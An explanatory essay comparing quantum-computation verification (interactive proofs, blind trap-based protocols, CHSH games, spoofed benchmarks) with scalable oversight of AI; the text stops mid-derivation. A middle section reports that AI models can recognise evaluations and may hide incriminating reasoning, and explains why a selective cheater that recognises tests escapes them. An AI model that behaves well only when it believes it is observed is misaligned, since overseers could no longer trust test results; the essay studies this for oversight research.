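# What checking quantum computers teaches about overseeing AI systems stronger than their overseers

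## Why compare checking a quantum computer with checking an AI?

Quantum verification is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how someone with only an ordinary computer can tell whether a quantum computer has given a correct answer. Scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research, covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot check directly. In both fields, a weaker party has to decide whether to believe a stronger one that may be faulty or dishonest.

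Researchers in quantum verification have proved that, under stated conditions, a weak checker will catch a wrong answer with high probability, however the quantum computer behaves. In AI safety, most of the evidence comes from experiments. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described recent progress in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) as almost entirely empirical. He also raised the common fear that methods found by trial and error will stop working on a system much stronger than the ones they were tested on. A theorem that covers every possible behaviour would remove the reason for that fear, so it is worth asking whether the conditions behind the quantum theorems could also hold for AI.

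### Why a quantum computer's answers are hard to check

An ordinary, or classical, computer stores bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ complex numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. At n = 500, there are more amplitudes than the estimated number of particles in the universe (Aharonov and Vazirani, 2012, *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?*). Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. A measurement returns a single string of bits, with probability equal to the squared size of that string's amplitude. Quantum programmers try to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

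Quantum computers appear to solve some problems exponentially faster than classical computers. For example, Peter Shor's algorithm finds the prime factors of a large number exponentially faster than any known classical method. A quantum computer could also simulate other quantum systems, such as molecules and materials, which is why the physicist Richard Feynman originally proposed one.

Theorists call a computation efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the input's length n (such as n² or n³), not like 2ⁿ. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. BPP is the corresponding class for classical computers that can flip coins. BQP contains every problem in BPP, and most theorists believe it is larger, though nobody has proved it.

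The usual way to check a calculation is to repeat it, but for a problem outside BPP a classical computer would need far too long. Some answers can be checked without repeating the calculation. *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*, an October 2007 blog post by Aaronson, gives the example of a quantum computer that finds the factors of a 5,000-digit number. Anyone can multiply the factors together and compare the result with the original number, without believing in quantum mechanics or even knowing what it is. The factors are a witness, a short piece of evidence that a classical computer can check quickly.

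Now suppose a physicist describes two hundred interacting particles to the quantum computer and asks whether measuring one of them a second later will probably give 1. The machine returns "yes", and the physicist cannot check this answer by multiplying numbers together. A second quantum computer could repeat the simulation, but a sceptic has the same reason to doubt the second machine as the first.

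Most quantum computations are probably more like the simulation than like factoring. *Verification of quantum computation*, a survey by Gheorghiu, Kapourniotis and Kashefi (2017), reports a general belief that some problems in BQP have no witness that a classical computer could check. It adds that even if a witness existed, the quantum computer would have to find it, and for some problems it probably could not. According to Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, few of the problems with a dramatic quantum speed-up will be as easy to check as factoring.

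### Interactive proofs

A checker who cannot get a witness can still ask questions. An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a prover tries to convince a randomised verifier that a statement is true. The prover is the powerful, untrusted party that claims an answer and defends it. The verifier is the weaker, trusted party that decides whether to accept the claim. A good protocol has two properties:

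- Completeness: the verifier accepts an honest prover with a true claim with high probability.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does.

In Aharonov and Vazirani's formal definition, "high probability" means at least 2/3 in both cases. The verifier can make the chance of error as small as needed by running the protocol many times with fresh coin flips and taking the majority verdict.

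The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To show that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover can give the verifier the relabelling, which takes about n² steps to check for graphs with n points. Showing that they are not isomorphic looks much harder, since the prover would have to rule out every possible relabelling, and there are exponentially many.

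Interaction overcomes this difficulty by letting the verifier test the prover's claim that the two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier flips a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right. A prover making a false claim therefore has a 1/2ᵏ chance of guessing right in all k rounds, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

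The verifier in this example never learns how to tell the graphs apart. Aaronson remarks that the exchange also leaves no proof that others could check later. The verifier's confidence comes from the secret coin flip, and it would be the same if the prover were known to lie.

A theorem from the 1990s, IP = PSPACE, establishes which problems have proofs of this sort. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time classical verifier and a prover of unlimited power. It is equal to PSPACE, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

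BQP lies inside PSPACE because a classical computer can simulate a quantum computation using very little memory, though this takes exponential time. A quantum program is a sequence of gates, small operations on one or two qubits at a time. A gate can turn one string of bits into a combination of several, so the computation branches into exponentially many paths. The amplitude of a final string is the sum of the contributions from all the paths that end there. A classical computer can calculate these contributions one at a time, adding each to a running total and erasing its working before starting the next. Since IP = PSPACE, every BQP problem therefore has an interactive proof that an ordinary computer can check.

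This kind of proof does not settle the matter, because a quantum computer probably lacks the power to act as the honest prover. The prover states the value of an enormous sum, and the verifier asks for the values of related, simpler sums that depend on random numbers the verifier chooses. As Aharonov and Vazirani explain, a prover that starts with a false value must keep giving false values to stay consistent, until (with high probability) it makes a false claim so simple that the verifier can check it alone. An honest prover must be able to compute all these sums, which belong to #P, a class of counting problems. A typical problem is to count how many of the 2ⁿ ways of setting n true-or-false variables make a given logical formula true. Theorists do not believe that a quantum computer can do this efficiently, so it could have the right answer to the original question and still fail to get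 through the proof. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the fact that the protocol discards the quantum structure of the computation and keeps only the sum.

A user of quantum computers needs a doubly efficient proof system, in which an honest prover needs little more power than the computation itself and the verifier needs far less. The notation IP[V, P], from *A Quantum inspired proof of P^#P ⊆ IP* (2017), makes this requirement precise. It stands for the problems that have an interactive proof in which the verifier has power V and an honest prover needs only power P. Soundness must hold against a prover of any power, so the verifier cannot assume that a cheating machine is weak. The same requirement makes sense for AI, though this is an inference from the quantum case. An oversight method should allow an honest AI that developers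 can really build to convince its overseers, and should still work against a dishonest AI that is stronger than anyone expected.

### How the question arose

Daniel Gottesman, a quantum information theorist, seems to have been the first to ask, at a conference in February 2004, whether quantum computations have doubly efficient proofs. Aaronson credited him in the 2007 blog post, which turned the question into a public challenge. The post partly made fun of Stephen Wolfram, the founder of a software company, who had just awarded $25,000 for a theorem about a very small computing machine and had written that quantum computers would probably not work as the theory predicts. Aaronson offered $25 to anyone who could say whether a quantum computer that solves a problem can also "efficiently convince Wolfram that the solution is correct". Formally, the question is whether every problem in BQP has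 an interactive proof with a prover in BQP and a verifier in BPP.

He would also pay for a negative result relative to an oracle, a black box that every party can question but none can look inside. He didn't require an outright "no" for the 25 dollars, because it would imply that P, the problems a classical computer can solve in polynomial time, is smaller than PSPACE, which is a famous unsolved problem. He guessed that the answer is yes in the real world and no for some oracles.

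Also in 2007, Umesh Vazirani, one of the founders of quantum complexity theory, asked whether quantum mechanics is a falsifiable theory, and he later set out the problem in a paper with Dorit Aharonov. Physicists test a theory by predicting the result of an experiment and comparing the prediction with the actual result. For classical physics this is always possible in principle, because a computer can simulate a classical system with at most a polynomial slowdown. For a large quantum system, computing the prediction takes exponential time. Physicists have confirmed some predictions of quantum theory to one part in 10¹², but only in systems of low complexity. Even a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of very many atoms in a shared quantum state, effectively behaves as a two-level system. If quantum mechanics broke down only in large and complicated systems, these experiments would not have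 revealed it.

Vazirani observed that Shor's algorithm lets physicists test quantum mechanics without predicting an experiment's exact result. They cannot predict the factors the algorithm will find, but they can predict that multiplying those factors will give the original number. Aharonov and Vazirani wanted to extend this approach to quantum mechanics in general by treating nature as the prover in an interactive proof. A physicist would run a series of experiments and check whether the results fit together as the proof requires. A failed check would show that either the theory or the preparation of an experiment was wrong, but not which.

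The question also had a commercial version. Aharonov, Ben-Or and Eban (2008), in *Interactive Proofs For Quantum Computations*, expected the first quantum computers to be so expensive that customers would send their problems to companies they had no reason to trust. These customers would accept quantum mechanics but doubt the machine. *The Quantum Wave in Computing* (2018), a Quantum Frontiers blog post for general readers, explains that a protocol that assumes quantum mechanics is correct does not test quantum mechanics, and gives no protection against a device with powers beyond quantum physics. It does protect against deliberate deception and faulty hardware. The customer's problem is the closer parallel to AI oversight, where the doubt is also about a particular machine's answer.

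Partial solutions came quickly, and each relaxed one part of the challenge. Aharonov, Ben-Or and Eban gave the verifier a quantum device that holds three qubits at a time. The verifier has to trust this device, but can then check a quantum computation of any polynomial length. In 2009 Aaronson reported in another blog post, *The QIS workshop*, that Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi had come close to an answer with a method that hides the computation from the machine performing it. *How to Verify a Quantum Computation* (Broadbent, 2018) requires only a verifier that can prepare single random qubits, and proves soundness without assuming that any problem is hard for the prover. Other researchers kept the verifier fully classical and gave it two or more quantum provers that cannot communicate with each other. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev, a doctoral student at Berkeley, won the 25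 dollars with a protocol for a fully classical verifier and a single quantum prover. Her protocol is sound as long as the prover cannot break a certain kind of encryption.

Nobody yet knows the answer to the strictest form of the original question, whether a single quantum computer can prove its answers to a purely classical verifier without any cryptographic assumption. Aaronson and colleagues listed it as a longstanding open problem in April 2026. The existing quantum theorems therefore depend on conditions, and someone overseeing an AI can apply one only if something in the AI setting satisfies its conditions.

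### Who connected the two fields

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, brought complexity theory into the discussion of AI oversight. It sorts tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise and compares the resulting levels with complexity classes. Tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a picture, correspond to P. Tasks a person cannot perform but can judge on sight, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, correspond to NP, the class of problems whose answers have a witness that a classical computer can check. In harder tasks, even a full explanation may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. One of the paper's examples is judging a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do. Only a player about as strong as the program could judge the move alone.

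Factoring would sit with the backflip on this scale, and simulating two hundred particles would sit with the Go move. This placement is an inference, because Irving and colleagues built their scale from classical complexity classes. For the hardest tasks, they proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing claims before a weaker judge. They showed that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if the judge is an efficient algorithm and both debaters play perfectly. This is the same class as in IP = PSPACE, and the result has a similar limitation, because it allows the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described the complexity arguments as only analogies, and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

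People link AI safety to quantum computing as much as papers do. Paul Christiano, the second author, was Aaronson's student at MIT and worked on quantum computing before he moved to AI safety. In 2022 OpenAI invited Aaronson to spend a year on what theoretical computer science could do for AI safety. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from late that year, Aaronson recalled that the OpenAI researchers brought up IP = PSPACE when they first approached him. They thought results of this kind were an excellent model for AI safety, with a powerful AI in place of the prover. According to his 2025 talk, they asked whether such theorems could show how a weak but trustworthy verifier, either a human or a primitive AI, might force a powerful and untrustworthy AI to tell the truth.

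Specialists took the comparison seriously enough to hire for it, but that is weak evidence that it works. In both talks Aaronson raised the objection that the theorems need a mathematical statement of the claim being checked, and nobody has one for a claim like "this AI will do what people want". By 2025 he still hoped for something exciting from this direction, but he had no systematic answer to what theorists could contribute to alignment.

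The table compares the two kinds of checking part by part. Aaronson's account covers the verifier, the prover and the problem of stating things exactly. The other pairings are inferences from the literature of the two fields.

| Quantum verification | AI oversight | Standing of the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| A classical verifier that follows its program exactly | A person, or a weaker AI that people trust | In doubt: people make mistakes, and prior beliefs sway their judgement |
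| A quantum prover that may be faulty or dishonest | An AI system stronger than its overseers | Close |
| Factors, which anyone can multiply | Work that a person can judge on sight, such as a backflip | Close |
| A simulation with no known witness | Work with flaws too subtle for a person to notice | In doubt: theorists can define a missing witness exactly, but not a missed flaw |
| An exact statement of the problem | A goal such as "do what people want" | In doubt: most such goals have no exact statement |
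| An honest prover that needs only the power of BQP | An honest AI that developers can build | In doubt: no complexity class describes what an AI can do |
| Two or more provers that cannot communicate | Copies of an AI that cannot communicate | In doubt: copies may act alike without any messages |
| A cryptographic problem that the prover cannot solve | A problem that the AI cannot solve | In doubt: the AI may have ways to cheat that do not involve solving it |

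## How can a guarantee hold against every way of cheating?

Soundness holds against every possible prover, so the verifier does not have to foresee a particular trick or be cleverer than the prover. In the graph example, a prover whose claim was false could only guess the secret coin flip, even with unlimited computing power.

A test suite gives a different kind of assurance. Suppose a machine correctly solves 10,000 test problems with known answers. If the real problems come from the same source as the tests, and the machine treats both alike, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of the real problems. But a dishonest machine may not treat them alike. It could solve every test problem correctly and still give a false answer to the one problem that matters.

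A verifier can still build a sound protocol out of tests, as long as the prover cannot tell which tasks are tests. The best-studied example is in Fitzsimons and Kashefi's *Unconditionally Verifiable Blind Quantum Computation* (2012). It defines a protocol as ε-verifiable if the verifier accepts an incorrect result with probability at most ε, whatever strategy the prover uses.

### Running a program without learning it

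Fitzsimons and Kashefi's verifier has an ordinary computer and a device that prepares one qubit at a time. The prover does all the large-scale quantum work without learning which computation it is performing, a property called blindness.

The protocol uses measurement-based quantum computing. The machine first joins many qubits into one large entangled state, which can't be described by listing each qubit's state separately. It then measures the qubits one by one. The joining pattern is a graph, with a qubit at each point and a two-qubit gate along each line, and it can be the same for every program of a given size. Programs differ in the angles at which the machine measures the qubits. Each angle can depend on earlier results, so the verifier sends the angles one at a time.

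To hide the program, the verifier prepares each qubit at a random angle θ, one of the eight multiples of 45°, and sends it to the machine. The program's own angles are also multiples of 45°. When the program calls for a measurement at angle φ, the verifier tells the machine to measure at

δ = φ + θ + r × 180°,

where r is a secret coin flip, 0 or 1. The result depends only on the difference between the preparation angle and the measurement angle, so θ cancels out and the program runs as intended. Adding 180° swaps the two possible results, and the verifier swaps them back whenever r is 1.

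For example, if φ = 90°, θ = 135° and r = 1, the machine receives an instruction to measure at 405°, which is the same as 45°. A program with φ = 0° would give the same instruction if θ were 225°. Since θ is equally likely to be any of the eight angles, so is δ, whatever the program. The machine holds the qubit but cannot read θ from it, because no measurement can reliably tell overlapping quantum states apart. As Gheorghiu and colleagues explain, even a machine with unlimited computing power learns at most an upper bound on the size of the computation.

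### Hiding the tests

A machine that cannot read a program can still ruin it. To detect this, the verifier hides traps among the working qubits. A trap is a qubit whose measurement result the verifier knows in advance.

The gate that joins two qubits does not entangle them if either is simply 0 or 1. The verifier therefore surrounds each trap with dummy qubits, each set at random to 0 or 1, to isolate it from the rest of the graph. An isolated qubit always gives the same result when the machine measures it at its preparation angle, so the verifier knows what an honest machine will report. A dummy set to 1 also turns the neighbouring trap by 180°. The verifier allows for this turn, so the trap also checks whether the machine applied the joining gates.

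The machine can't tell traps, dummies and working qubits apart, because each one arrives in a random-looking state, followed by a random-looking angle. If any trap gives the wrong result, the verifier throws away the answer.

### From every strategy to a list of simple errors

A dishonest machine has infinitely many options. It could entangle the verifier's qubits with a private memory, or choose each action in the light of all the messages so far. Fitzsimons and Kashefi's proof covers all of these options in four steps:

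1. Describe the machine's behaviour as an honest run followed by one extra operation. Because of blindness, nothing the machine sees depends on the position of the trap, so the extra operation cannot depend on it either.
2. Break the extra operation down into Pauli operators. A Pauli operator does one of four things to each qubit: it leaves the qubit alone, swaps 0 and 1, reverses the sign of the amplitude for 1, or does both.
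3. Average over the verifier's secret angles and coin flips. The averaging cancels all interference between different Pauli operators. What remains is an ordinary lottery, in which the machine applies one pattern of simple errors with some probability, another pattern with another probability, and so on.
4. Check each pattern. A pattern that changes a classical answer must disturb at least one measured qubit. If the trap is equally likely to be at any of the m positions, the pattern disturbs the trap with probability at least 1/m.

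The proof holds whatever the machine is trying to do, because the verifier's randomness reduces every strategy to a random choice from a finite list of errors, and the traps can catch every error on that list.

A single trap gives only a weak guarantee. For a computation with m qubits, the machine can get a wrong classical answer accepted with probability at most 1 − 1/m, which is 99.9% when m is 1,000. Fitzsimons and Kashefi strengthen the guarantee by adding many traps and encoding the computation in an error-correcting code. The machine must then damage many qubits to change the answer, and each attempt risks hitting a trap. The chance of an undetected wrong answer falls exponentially, while the extra work grows only polynomially.

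### What the verifier must be trusted to do

The theorem protects the verifier from the prover, but not from its own mistakes. Fitzsimons and Kashefi assume that the verifier always follows the protocol. It must prepare the right states, choose its angles and trap positions at random, keep them secret, and do the arithmetic correctly. The preparation device must not leak the secrets either, for instance by taking slightly longer to prepare a dummy than a trap. However, the review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) reports a 2015 proof that the scheme tolerates small imperfections in the prepared qubits.

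Mohamed and Al-Kuwari (2026), in *Where to Hide the Traps*, add that the verifier must not reveal any test result before the protocol ends. They also show that the verifier can make the design public, including the exact probability of placing a trap at each position, because only the positions actually drawn have to stay secret. The verifier can draw new positions for every run.

### The odds of escaping

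*Verifying BQP Computations on Noisy Devices with Minimal Overhead* (Leichtle, Music and colleagues, 2021) moved the traps into separate test rounds. The verifier sends the machine many jobs of the same size and shape. Some run the real program, while the others contain only traps and dummies. Blindness prevents the machine from telling them apart.

Suppose a verifier sends 100 rounds in random order, 99 tests and one real computation, and notices any tampering with a test. A device that corrupts two or more rounds is certain to hit a test, so its best plan is to corrupt exactly one, which is the real one with probability 1/100. If the device can narrow the real round down to five candidates and corrupts one of them, it escapes detection with probability 1/5. If it can recognise the real round, it always escapes detection, however many tests the verifier adds.

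Even with perfect hiding, adding tests to a single real round only slowly reduces the device's chance of cheating successfully. It would take 999 tests to bring that chance down to 1/1,000. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari prove that, with one real round among T tests, a general cheater's chance cannot be made to fall faster than in proportion to 1/T. But against a machine that makes the same error in every round, the chance falls exponentially. Hidden tests are therefore much better at finding a machine with a constant fault than one that cheats selectively.

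Leichtle and colleagues overcame the slow rate by repeating the real computation as well as the tests and taking the majority answer. Suppose 50 of the 100 rounds are real, and an honest device would give the same answer in all 50. A cheating device has to corrupt at least 26 real rounds without corrupting any test rounds. If it cannot tell the rounds apart, its chance of success is below (1/2)²⁶, or about one in 67 million. Leichtle and colleagues proved that the error is exponentially small even if the device entangles its attacks across rounds. Earlier papers had claimed this without proof.

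Majority voting still depends on hiding the tests. Suppose the device cheats on 26 rounds, and each has an independent 90% chance of being a real computation rather than a test. The device then escapes detection with probability 0.9²⁶, or about 6%. If the chance per round rises to 99%, it escapes about 77% of the time.

The probability that an accepted answer is wrong can also be higher than ε. Gheorghiu and colleagues point out that these protocols limit only the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted. In the example with one real round, a device that cheats every time passes only 1% of the time, but whenever it passes, the answer is wrong. A customer who kept trying this device until an answer passed would get a wrong one. The guarantee is useful only to someone who treats a failed test as a reason to stop trusting the device.

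### AI systems that recognise tests

AI developers often test a model by putting it in an invented situation, such as one where it could exceed its permissions, and recording what it does. Such a test works like a hidden test round only if the model can't tell it from real use.

In the quantum case, blindness hides which tasks are tests, because a quantum computer can carry out instructions that look random to it. An AI model has to read its task to do it, and encrypting the task would not solve the problem. Fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data, could hide a prompt from the company that runs the model, but the model would still compute the same function of the prompt. If its answer to the readable prompt depends on signs of a test, so will its answer to the encrypted prompt. This is an inference from how the encryption works, not a result from the literature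 on AI testing.

Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's ability to recognise tests. They measure it in two main ways. They count how often the model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, or they train a linear probe to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt.

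*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness, measured with probes, grew with model size according to a power law across 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

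A probe shows that a model's activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the model uses this information. The probe may also be picking up differences in style between test prompts and other prompts. Even so, a quantum protocol's guarantee would fail here, because its proof requires that the machine receive no information about whether it is being tested.

Developers now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. They measure it with different tests and methods, so the results do not form a single trend.

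| Model | Measurement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Internal and external analysis | The model can often tell tests from real use, even when it does not mention this |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Analysis of internal activations | Signs that the model considers it may be in a test, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Comments in written reasoning | About 30% more than for Claude Opus 4.6 |
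| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Rates of awareness and of reasoning about grading | "Significant, and not always verbalized" |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Comments in written reasoning | Significantly more than in earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Comments in written reasoning | Much more than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol |

The Opus 4.6 finding comes from Anthropic's card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The Mythos Preview figures come from *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's results. According to the summary, Anthropic attributed the 30% rise mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, with little change in how it reasons about tests. Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the Sonnet 5 result comes from Anthropic's card for that model. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported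 the comparison between Astra and Sol in September 2026.

Counts of written comments probably miss some cases of evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Transformer concluded that Astra's true rate of awareness may be higher than its comments suggest.

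Evaluators disagree about how much evaluation awareness matters. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes hints of it that seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. The blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that it had not yet distorted Opus 4.6's results much. But Apollo Research, an independent organisation, tested Astra before its release and drew less comfort from its results. It wrote, in a statement quoted by Transformer, that given the higher rates of awareness, low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

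Which view is right depends on what the tests are for. If a developer wants to estimate how often a well-meaning model makes mistakes, awareness of being tested matters only to the extent that it changes how the model behaves. But if the developer wants to rule out a model that behaves well only when observed, the ability to recognise tests is enough to undermine the evidence. The first model is like a device with a constant fault, and the second is like one that cheats selectively.

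Developers can make tests harder to recognise by drawing them from real work. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Such a simulation is closer to a hidden test round than an invented scenario is, but OpenAI has no proof that the model cannot tell it from real use. Most coding tasks also lack a trap with a known result, so something has to judge whether the model misbehaved. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

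### A quantum benchmark that classical computers can fake

Many well-known quantum experiments do not use sound protocols either. In 2019 Google announced the first demonstration of quantum supremacy, which means using a quantum device to do a computation that a classical computer cannot do in a practical amount of time. Google's device ran randomly chosen quantum circuits and returned strings of bits. The researchers checked the strings with a statistical test called linear cross-entropy benchmarking.

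An ideal quantum computer running a random circuit would produce some strings more often than others. The test looks up the ideal probability of each string that the device returned, takes the average, and calculates

score = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability) − 1,

where n is the number of qubits. Strings picked uniformly at random score about 0, because their average ideal probability is 1/2ⁿ. A perfect device scores about 1 on a typical large random circuit, because it returns likely strings more often. Noise pulls the score down towards 0.

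A good score shows that the strings are likely ones, but not that they came from running the circuit. A classical program can also pass if it finds enough strings with above-average probability. Aaronson and Gunn (2019), in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, gave a reason to think that no efficient program could do this. The simplest estimate of the probability that a random circuit outputs a particular string, such as all zeros, is 1/2ⁿ. They assumed that no efficient classical algorithm can estimate this probability with even slightly lower mean squared error, and proved that faking the test would then be hard too.

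*Classically Spoofing System Linear Cross Entropy Score Benchmarking* (2024) cites a result that disproves the assumption behind the benchmark, along with efficient classical algorithms that spoof the benchmark. *Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking in Shallow Quantum Circuits* (2020) gives an early attack on circuits with few layers of gates. *A game of quantum advantage* (2020) describes another method, which fixes some of the output bits in advance so that the probabilities of the remaining outputs are much easier to compute. This method produced many samples with a score close to that reported from an experiment.

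Other researchers proposed a variant of the test for simulations of physical systems, based on a different assumption and on circuits with a different structure. The 2024 paper shows that classical algorithms can fake this variant too when the experiment is very noisy. It concludes that a replacement must rule out every attack based on the known algorithms. Soundness would also require ruling out attacks that nobody has thought of.

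The benchmark's second limitation is that its score depends on the ideal probabilities, which experimenters have to calculate by simulating the circuit on a classical computer. When a circuit is too large to simulate, they have to estimate the score, for example from smaller or simpler circuits.

None of this suggests that Google faked its results. Experimenters who trust their own device can use the score to measure how noisy it is, but a customer who can't trust the device would learn much less from it. AI benchmarks have a similar weakness, although this comparison is again an inference. A high score shows that the answers have the property the benchmark measures, but the system may have found another way to produce that property.

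### What experiments have achieved

Experimenters have also run small versions of the hidden-test protocols. *Experimental verification of quantum computations* (2013) reports one that used photons, which are particles of light. Because the experiment had so few qubits, the traps were put in separate runs and mixed at random with the real ones, so that the server could not tell which was which. The number of runs of each kind and the number of qubits determined an upper limit on the probability that a server would pass the trap runs but give a wrong answer in the real ones.

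Later experiments moved to other hardware. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari cite a demonstration, published in 2024, in which a server made of trapped ions (electrically charged atoms held in place by electric fields) received qubits from a client using photons. *Verifiable blind observable estimation* (2025) lists two further experiments. In one, several clients shared a photonic network. The other ran entirely on a trapped-ion chip, which avoids sending qubits between machines. But if the same hardware prepares the secret qubits and runs the computation, the customer must assume that the secrets do not leak from one part to the other. Such an experiment can therefore provide good evidence about noise but weaker protection against deception.

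Some related experiments test only part of what a verifier needs. *Blind Quantum Computation on a Modular Superconducting Processor* (2026) extends blindness to superconducting circuits, a leading type of quantum hardware. Blindness keeps a program private but does not by itself show that the answer is correct. Experimenters have also worked on protocols that rely on cryptography and use a fully classical verifier, as in *Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation* (2022).

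Noise has been one of the main obstacles to larger experiments. In the early protocols, the verifier rejects an answer if a single trap fails, so even an honest but slightly noisy machine would fail constantly. In the protocol by Leichtle and colleagues, the verifier accepts a limited share of failed test rounds. The limit depends on how often the program gives a wrong answer and how many kinds of test round are needed to cover every qubit. If the program is wrong a third of the time and two kinds of test are enough, the limit can be set anywhere below one failed test in eight. The error still shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. Tolerating failed tests depends on repeating the real computation, and Mohamed and Al-Kuwari show that it is not sound when there is only one real round.

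*Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* names two other obstacles to using the original trap protocol on a large scale. One is the number of extra qubits the traps require, which separate test rounds avoid. The other is that photons are well suited to carrying the verifier's qubits, but the machine that receives them may store its own qubits in matter, such as ions. The system would then need a reliable connection between the two, which the review describes as likely to be a crucial challenge for practical use.

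## What does keeping provers apart achieve, and can copies of an AI be kept apart?

Hidden tests work only if the prover cannot tell what the verifier is checking. In the trap protocols, the verifier keeps this secret by using a trusted device that prepares single qubits. A verifier with no quantum equipment can get a similar effect by questioning two provers separately. Each prover hears only its own question, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit the other's question.

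The Magic Square game, an example in *MIP∗ = RE* by Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, shows how this works. The task is to fill a 3 × 3 grid with 0s and 1s so that every row and the first two columns have even sums, while the third column has an odd sum. This is impossible, because the total of all nine cells would have to be even when added by rows and odd when added by columns.

Suppose two provers claim to have a solution anyway. The verifier picks one of the six rows and columns at random, then one of its three cells. It asks the first prover for all three values in that row or column and the second prover for the value in that cell. It accepts if the three values have the right sum and the two provers agree on that cell.

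A single machine that heard both questions could always pass by making up three values with the right sum and repeating one of them. Separated provers cannot do this. The second prover's answers amount to a completed grid, and at least one row or column must have the wrong sum. If the verifier asks the first prover about that row or column, the first prover must either give a wrong sum or contradict the grid in at least one cell. There are 18 possible pairs of questions and the provers fail on at least one, so they pass with probability at most 17/18. Their chance of passing 250 rounds, with fresh random questions each time, is less than one in a million.

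### The CHSH game

The most famous game of this kind is the CHSH game, which Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt derived from earlier theoretical work by the physicist John Bell. *Classical command of quantum systems via rigidity of CHSH games* (Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani, 2012) made it the basis of a protocol for checking quantum computers.

The verifier sends a random bit a to one device, Alice, and an independent random bit b to another, Bob. Alice replies with a bit x and Bob with a bit y. They win if x and y are equal, except when a and b are both 1. In that case, they win if x and y differ.

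Classical devices can win at most 75% of the time on average. Suppose each device has a fixed answer to each of its two questions. To win on the question pairs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), all four answers must be equal, but then the devices lose on (1,1). They can therefore win on at most three of the four pairs. Shared random numbers don't help, because they only let the devices choose between fixed strategies that each win at most 75% of the time.

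Quantum devices can do better if they share an entangled pair of qubits. Suppose the qubits are photons, and each device measures its photon with a polarising filter. For a suitable entangled pair, two filters whose angles differ by d give the same result with probability cos²d. Alice sets her filter to 22.5° if a = 0 and to −22.5° if a = 1. Bob sets his to 0° if b = 0 and to 45° if b = 1. For the three pairs of questions that require equal answers, the filters differ by 22.5°, so the answers match with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 85.4%. When both questions are 1, the filters differ by 67.5°, and the answers differ with the same probability. Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum strategy does better.

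Over many games, the gap between 75% and 85.4% is easy to see. Two classical devices have less than one chance in 10²¹ of winning 8,000 games out of 10,000.

All of this depends on the devices being unable to communicate. If Alice could tell Bob her question, even classical devices could win every game, or lose some on purpose to score exactly 85.4%. A good score therefore cannot show that the devices are isolated, so the verifier has to establish that another way.

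### Why a near-maximal score pins down the devices

Two isolated devices that score close to 85.4% must be playing in almost exactly one way. Reichardt and colleagues proved that if the devices win with probability ε below the maximum, their shared state is within a distance proportional to √ε of an ideal entangled pair, and their measurements are equally close to the ideal ones. Under this property, called rigidity, the devices can still store the pair in any form and hold other qubits that play no part in the game.

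The proof starts from a formula for the probability of winning. Let A₀ and A₁ be the operators (matrices) that describe Alice's measurements for her two questions, and B₀ and B₁ the operators for Bob's, with the values +1 and −1 standing for the answers 0 and 1. For every strategy,

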